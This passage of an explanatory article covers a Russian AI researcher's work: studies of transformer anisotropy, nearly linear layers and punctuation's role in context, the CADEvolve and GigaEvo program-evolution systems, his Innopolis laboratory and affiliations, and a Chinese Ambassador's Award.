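The other was intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions needed to describe the data. Points on a crumpled sheet of paper have three coordinates, but the sheet has only two dimensions. The team estimated intrinsic dimension by comparing the distances from each embedding to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In *d* dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a fraction 2^(−*d*) of the points. That is half the points in one dimension, a quarter in two dimensions and about 0.1% in ten dimensions.

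Decoders, the transformers that generate text one token at a time, had the highest anisotropy in their middle layers. Anisotropy was more even across the layers of encoders, which read a whole text at once to represent its meaning. In decoders, the intrinsic dimension rose sharply early in training and later fell. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggested that the models first spread information over many dimensions and then compress it into concepts, but their measurements do not identify any concepts. The team left open how anisotropy affects a model's performance and noted that the pattern might depend on the training data and settings.

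### Nearly linear layers

The second study is about how much each layer changes the embeddings. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, asked whether one matrix could do nearly the same job as a whole layer. They collected the embeddings of many tokens before a layer (*X*) and after it (*Y*), subtracted the average from each set and scaled both to the same overall size. They then looked for the matrix *A* that best converts one into the other:

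linearity = 1 − min over *A* of ‖*XA* − *Y*‖²

A score of 1 means that a matrix reproduces the layer's effect exactly, and 0 means that no matrix helps. Suppose each embedding is a single number, and three tokens have the values −1, 0 and 1. If the layer doubles them, the score is 1. If it squares them, the results are 1, 0 and 1, and the score is 0.

The team found scores close to 1 in all the decoders they tested, with a headline figure of 0.99. Much of this linearity comes from the residual connection, a standard feature of transformers. Each layer adds something to an embedding rather than replacing it, and the running total is called the residual stream. If the addition is small, the layer almost copies its input, and copying is a linear operation.

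In the example above, suppose the layer squares each number, multiplies the result by 0.1 and adds it to the original. The outputs are −0.9, 0 and 1.1, and the linearity score is about 0.997. The layer's own contribution (0.1, 0 and 0.1) still scores 0.

Razzhigaev and colleagues ran the corresponding test on real models by subtracting each layer's input from its output. Linearity fell significantly, and they acknowledged that the layers are less simple than the first result implies. The 0.99 is therefore mainly evidence that each layer makes a small change, and small nonlinear changes can add up over dozens of layers. The team also found that in some layers of one model, OPT-1.3B, a few tokens departed much further from linearity than the rest. An average over all tokens can hide these cases, even if they strongly affect the answer.

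The abstract describes the property as exclusive to decoders. The study supports this only weakly, because the team examined mostly decoders, which they listed as a limitation.

They then tried to use the finding to make models smaller. Deleting the most linear layers made the models worse at predicting text, but the damage was smaller when they replaced those layers with matrices trained to imitate them. According to AIRI's 2024 report, replacing 5–10% of layers had no significant effect on test results. In a model with 24 layers, that is one or two layers, so the saving is modest. The result also doesn't imply that a matrix could replace most of the model.

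Linearity gradually fell while models learned from general text, and rose when the team trained them further for particular tasks. With the inputs subtracted, this further training raised the linearity score in all 28 combinations of model and task, by between 0.004 and 0.382.

In the last experiment, the team trained small models with an added penalty that pushed the embeddings in successive layers to point in similar directions. Unexpectedly, this made the layers less linear when measured with their inputs subtracted. The average score of a 650-million-parameter model on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, rose from 43.33 to 46.06. Much of the gain came from one test, where the score rose from 48.5 to 57.5, and two other scores fell. Razzhigaev and colleagues hypothesised that the model compensates for the similar embeddings by processing them more nonlinearly.

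### What punctuation contributes

A language model computes each token's embedding from the token and the text before it, so the embedding of a comma can contain information about the whole preceding sentence. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this information a token carries. They combined the token's embeddings from every layer into a single embedding and trained a copy of the language model to reconstruct the preceding text from it. The score is −log *P*, where *P* is the probability that the copy gives to the correct text, so a lower score means that the token carries more of the context.

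In the models the team examined, punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" had the lowest scores, while nouns had some of the highest. The team suggested that models use punctuation and determiners to collect the meaning of a passage, but noted that the measurement also depends on how they designed and trained the reconstruction system.

The researchers removed the tokens from test questions to see whether they matter in practice. In one version, GPT-4o deleted only the punctuation and stop words (common words such as "and" or "in") that it classified as unnecessary to the meaning. The table shows accuracy on BABILong, which requires a model to find facts scattered through a long text.

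| Model | Full text | No punctuation | No stop words or punctuation | GPT-4o's selection removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.420 | 0.377 | 0.322 | 0.387 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.373 | 0.322 | 0.314 | 0.312 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.388 | 0.359 | 0.307 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.366 | 0.333 | 0.322 | 0.308 |

Removing punctuation alone lowered scores by three to five percentage points here and by about one point on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. These losses suggest that models make some use of punctuation, but they don't establish that it stores the context. Commas and full stops also show where one statement ends and the next begins, and text without them looks unlike most of what the models were trained on. Oddly, Mistral and Qwen did slightly worse with GPT-4o's supposedly harmless edits than with every stop word and punctuation mark removed.

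Razzhigaev and colleagues also reported a strong correlation between how much context a token carries and how linearly the layers transform it, though their figures for 13 models range from 0.05 to 0.56. The highest would account for only about 31% of the variation, and the lowest for almost none. Other researchers have since cited this line of work in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) and *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026).

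The team released its methods as free tools with an online demonstration. One is the logit lens, an existing technique that applies a model's final output step to the embeddings in earlier layers to show which word the model would produce if it stopped there. When the team gave Llama-3-8B the German words for one to seven, the middle layers mostly produced English words, and the German words appeared in later layers. The team suggested that the model may translate into English internally. But they cautioned that the technique may misrepresent what the earlier layers do, because the output step was trained only for the last layer.

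## Generative design, the Innopolis laboratory and his current role

In 2025, while continuing to lead FusionBrain, Kuznetsov took on a second laboratory, which AIRI runs jointly with Innopolis University, a technical university near Kazan. He also co-authored two papers on systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites computer programs and automatic checks determine which versions to keep. One system searches for solutions to mathematical problems, and the other produces designs for engineering parts.

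### The Innopolis laboratory and his posts in 2026

The joint laboratory works on multimodal generative AI. As of June 2025, it had recently opened under Kuznetsov's leadership, according to www1.ru's *Chinese Ambassador's Award for Breakthrough in Multimodal AI Honors Scientist from Innopolis*. His hello.cv profile calls it the "Multimodal industrial research laboratory", which suggests a focus on applied work for companies. AIRI's *Results 2024* already listed joint laboratories with universities and industrial partners among the institute's activities.

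There is little public evidence of what the laboratory has produced. Kuznetsov listed Innopolis University as an affiliation on the February 2026 paper about engineering parts, but none of his six co-authors did. The paper is therefore little evidence of what the laboratory's other staff have worked on.

He probably still headed both laboratories in December 2026, though the latest dated evidence is several months old. His other affiliation on the February paper is "FusionBrain Lab, AXXX". "AXXX" is unexplained and appears where AIRI's name normally would. His Hugging Face profile still listed AIRI and the FusionBrain Laboratory as his organisations in May 2026, but without a job title. Ivan Oseledets was still AIRI's chief executive when the Russian newspaper *Vedomosti* interviewed him in October 2026.

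Kuznetsov's position at Sber is less clear. In January 2026 his hello.cv profile still listed his executive post at Sber AI with a 2022 start date and no end date. But the November 2025 paper on mathematical problems, which has authors from both AIRI and Sber, lists only AIRI as his affiliation.

### CADEvolve: programs that draw engineering parts

Engineers usually build a part in computer-aided design (CAD) software step by step, for example by drawing a flat outline, extruding it into a solid block, drilling holes and rounding the edges. A record of these steps is more useful than the finished shape alone, because an engineer can change one measurement and rebuild the part.

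A model needs many examples to learn to write such steps. The public collections contain little beyond outlines and extrusions, and lack operations such as spinning an outline around an axis to make a bottle or sweeping it along a curve to make a pipe.

In *CADEvolve*, Elistratov, Barannikov and colleagues (2026) produced the missing examples automatically. They started with 46 hand-written programs in CadQuery, a Python library for CAD. Each program is a parametric generator, which builds a part from a few measurements. One gear program, for instance, can draw gears of many sizes.

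The collection then grew in repeated rounds:

1. The system picks several existing generators at random as "parents".
2. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, describes new parts that should be more complex than the parents. It then writes a program for each, with the parents' code and some similar programs as examples.
3. The system runs each program and checks that it produces exactly one valid solid.
4. GPT-5-mini compares pictures of the solid from seven angles with the description.
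5. If a program fails a check, GPT-5-mini tries to repair it. Programs that pass every check join the collection and can become parents themselves.

The check in step 3 is mechanical. The check in step 4 is weaker because the same model writes the program and judges the result.

This process yielded 7,945 generators. The team chose several sets of measurements for each, which gave 74,918 programs for specific parts. A small model trained on these programs mostly reproduced the templates it had seen, and the results were too poor to report. The team therefore used GPT-5-mini to rewrite each program in up to ten ways without changing the shape, for a total of 744,780 programs. Elistratov and colleagues describe this collection as about 800,000 programs, but it contains only about 75,000 different sets of measurements.

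The retrained model wrote varied, working programs, but the shapes they produced were often far from the ones it was supposed to copy. The team showed the model shapes from two existing collections, ABC and ShapeNet, and ran the programs it wrote. Even when a program drew the wrong shape, it correctly described the shape it did draw, so the team could use the program and that shape as a new training example.

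The team also standardised the programs by centring each part, scaling its longest side to 200 units and rounding the measurements to whole numbers. A cube 10 units wide with holes at −2.5, 0 and 2.5 would become a cube 200 units wide with holes at −50, 0 and 50.

About a million programs remained after this step, and 69,201 of them, or 7%, came directly from the evolved generators. Most of the others were the model's attempts at ABC shapes. The team then added rotated copies of the parts and more varied outlines from an earlier collection, CAD-Recode. The final training set had 2.72 million programs.

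To test the data, they trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that accepts images, to write a CadQuery program from eight pictures of a part. The model first learned to imitate the training programs. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A program scored −10 if it failed and otherwise ten times its shape's overlap with the target, which is the volume the two shapes share divided by the volume they cover together. If two equal blocks share half their volume, the overlap is 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.33, and the score is about 3.3.

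The table compares the result with cadrille, an earlier model that two of the CADEvolve authors helped develop. DeepCAD, Fusion 360 and MCB are collections of test shapes, and MCB consists of mechanical components. Each cell gives the average overlap, then the share of programs that failed, both in per cent.

| Model and training | DeepCAD | Fusion 360 | MCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| cadrille, imitation only | 86.5 / 1.6 | 77.3 / 3.4 | 40.4 / 14.3 |
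| CADEvolve, imitation only | 72.1 / 19.0 | 71.1 / 18.2 | 42.0 / 32.0 |
| cadrille, with reinforcement learning | 92.2 / 0.1 | 84.6 / 0.1 | 47.6 / 2.5 |
| CADEvolve, same reinforcement data | 92.6 / 0.2 | 87.2 / 0.5 | 51.4 / 2.3 |
| CADEvolve, MCB shapes added | 91.1 / 0.1 | 84.0 / 0.2 | 55.2 / 0.4 |

With the same reinforcement learning data, CADEvolve beat cadrille on all three collections, though by only 0.4 points on DeepCAD. Before reinforcement learning, it did worse on two of them and failed far more often on all three. The model may have learned more operations from the new data, then learned to use them reliably through reinforcement learning.

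However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because CADEvolve received eight pictures of each part and cadrille only four. The extra views may account for some of the gain. Adding MCB shapes to the reinforcement data improved CADEvolve's results on MCB, but left it slightly behind cadrille on the other two collections.

Elistratov and colleagues acknowledged that their artificial parts may differ from those that companies design, and that converting CadQuery programs for other CAD software may be difficult. Both limitations matter for industrial use, since companies would want to edit the results in the software they already have.

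### GigaEvo: a search for mathematical constructions

The idea for CADEvolve came from AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. AlphaEvolve also uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps the best ones, but its purpose is to find better solutions to a given problem. The published description of AlphaEvolve left out many details. Khrulkov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) built an open version, *GigaEvo*, so that other researchers could study the method.

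The user gives GigaEvo a description of the problem, some starting programs and a way to score the answers. GigaEvo runs each program, and a language model then generates comments on which parts of the code help or hurt and why the program did better or worse than its parent programs. GigaEvo then sends the code and these comments to a language model to request an improved version.

GigaEvo sorts the programs into score ranges and keeps the best one in each range. Higher-scoring programs are more likely to become parents, but GigaEvo keeps some weaker ones in case they lead to useful programs. AlphaEvolve emphasises short lists of edits, but many open models made errors in that format, so Khrulkov and colleagues had the model write out the whole program each time.

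One of their tests was the Heilbronn problem, which is to place 11 points in a triangle of area 1 so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. There are 165 such triangles, and moving one point to enlarge one of them may shrink another. The language model writes a program to search for the points rather than choosing them itself. After 20 generations, GigaEvo reached a smallest area of 0.0364, compared with 0.0365 for AlphaEvolve, and the two arrangements looked the same.

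In another test, the program had to fit circles into a square with sides of length 1 and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. GigaEvo reached sums of 2.636 with 26 circles and 2.939 with 32, compared with AlphaEvolve's published 2.635 and 2.937. The arrangement of 26 circles was again nearly the same as AlphaEvolve's. Khrulkov and colleagues thought the small gain probably came from finer adjustment of the circles' positions and sizes.

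The results on kissing numbers were weaker. A kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions it is six, the number of coins that fit around another coin of the same size. In 12 dimensions the best known arrangement had 840 spheres, and the team hoped to beat it. The search stalled at about 500 with Qwen3, their usual model. It easily reached 840 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but got no further.

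Khrulkov and colleagues suspected that Gemini's training data included the known arrangement. If so, the result is better evidence of Gemini's recall than of GigaEvo's search ability. AlphaEvolve's advance on the kissing-number problem was in 11 dimensions, where it raised the record from 592 to 593. The GigaEvo team closely reproduced AlphaEvolve's results on the two geometry problems but reported no attempt to reproduce this record.

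They also tried two more practical tasks. In the first, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin without knowing what comes next. For one distribution of item sizes, GigaEvo's best program used 0.55% more bins than the ideal packing, compared with 0.68% more for the previous best, from Google DeepMind's FunSearch.

The second task was to judge whether Reddit comments broke a forum's rules. The measure was the probability of scoring a rule-breaking comment above an acceptable one, so guessing gives 0.5. GigaEvo improved the result on new comments from 0.670 to 0.783 by rewriting the prompt, and to 0.803 by also combining the model's answer with a simple formula. Some of the gain may have come from similarity scores that the researchers supplied after noticing that early programs repeatedly included attempts to measure how similar comments were.

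A later study by other researchers, *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), gives a reason for caution about such scores. It covers 121 runs of four similar systems, though not GigaEvo. The most common edits only adjusted numerical settings, while changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines added during the searches were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. A better score can therefore come from fine-tuning a known method, as GigaEvo's gain with 26 circles probably did.

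Kuznetsov and Oseledets, who had worked together on the OmniFusion report and the transformer studies, collaborated again on GigaEvo. Valentin Khrulkov is its first and corresponding author, Kuznetsov is seventh of the eight authors, and Oseledets is last. Khrulkov and Oseledets have since published on this kind of search without Kuznetsov, including a 2026 paper on simplifying quantum circuits. *EvoMem*, an August 2026 paper on improving code, cites the quantum circuit paper, GigaEvo and CADEvolve.

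### The Chinese Ambassador's Award and public statements

In June 2025 Kuznetsov was one of 20 young Russian researchers to receive the Chinese Ambassador's Award. The award drew 152 applications from more than 100 Russian scientific organisations, www1.ru reported. The Chinese Embassy and a union of Russian scientific and engineering associations set it up in 2020. It covers several fields, including AI, biomedicine and aerospace.

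Kuznetsov described the award as "a bridge between two scientific ecosystems" and said that progress in AI depends on international cooperation as well as technology. He and other winners were due to visit China that month. He wanted to discuss multimodal AI with Chinese researchers, compare approaches to industrial use and find topics for joint projects. GigaEvo and CADEvolve, both published after the planned visit, have no co-authors from Chinese institutions, though both projects used Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

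His other public appearances are mostly technical. In 2023 he taught HSE University's tutorial *Multimodal multitask models as a tool for generative artificial intelligence* with Elizaveta Goncharova and Vladimir Arkhipkin. One part was titled "Multimodal architectures - a way to artificial general intelligence", meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. The title suggests that the lecturers saw models combining text, images and sound as a route to such a system, though the outline doesn't forecast when it might arrive. The other part covered image and video generation, including how to teach a model about physics and geometry.

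Kuznetsov helps select talks for several Russian technology conferences, including YaTalks, AiConf and HighLoad++, and says on his hello.cv profile that he regularly appears on podcasts. He also claims there to have more than 170 peer-reviewed publications and an h-index of 19, meaning 19 of his papers have at least 19 citations each. His Hugging Face profile links to a Telegram channel called complete_ai and lists both deepfake synthesis and forgery detection among his interests. His readily available public statements contain little about the risks or regulation of AI.
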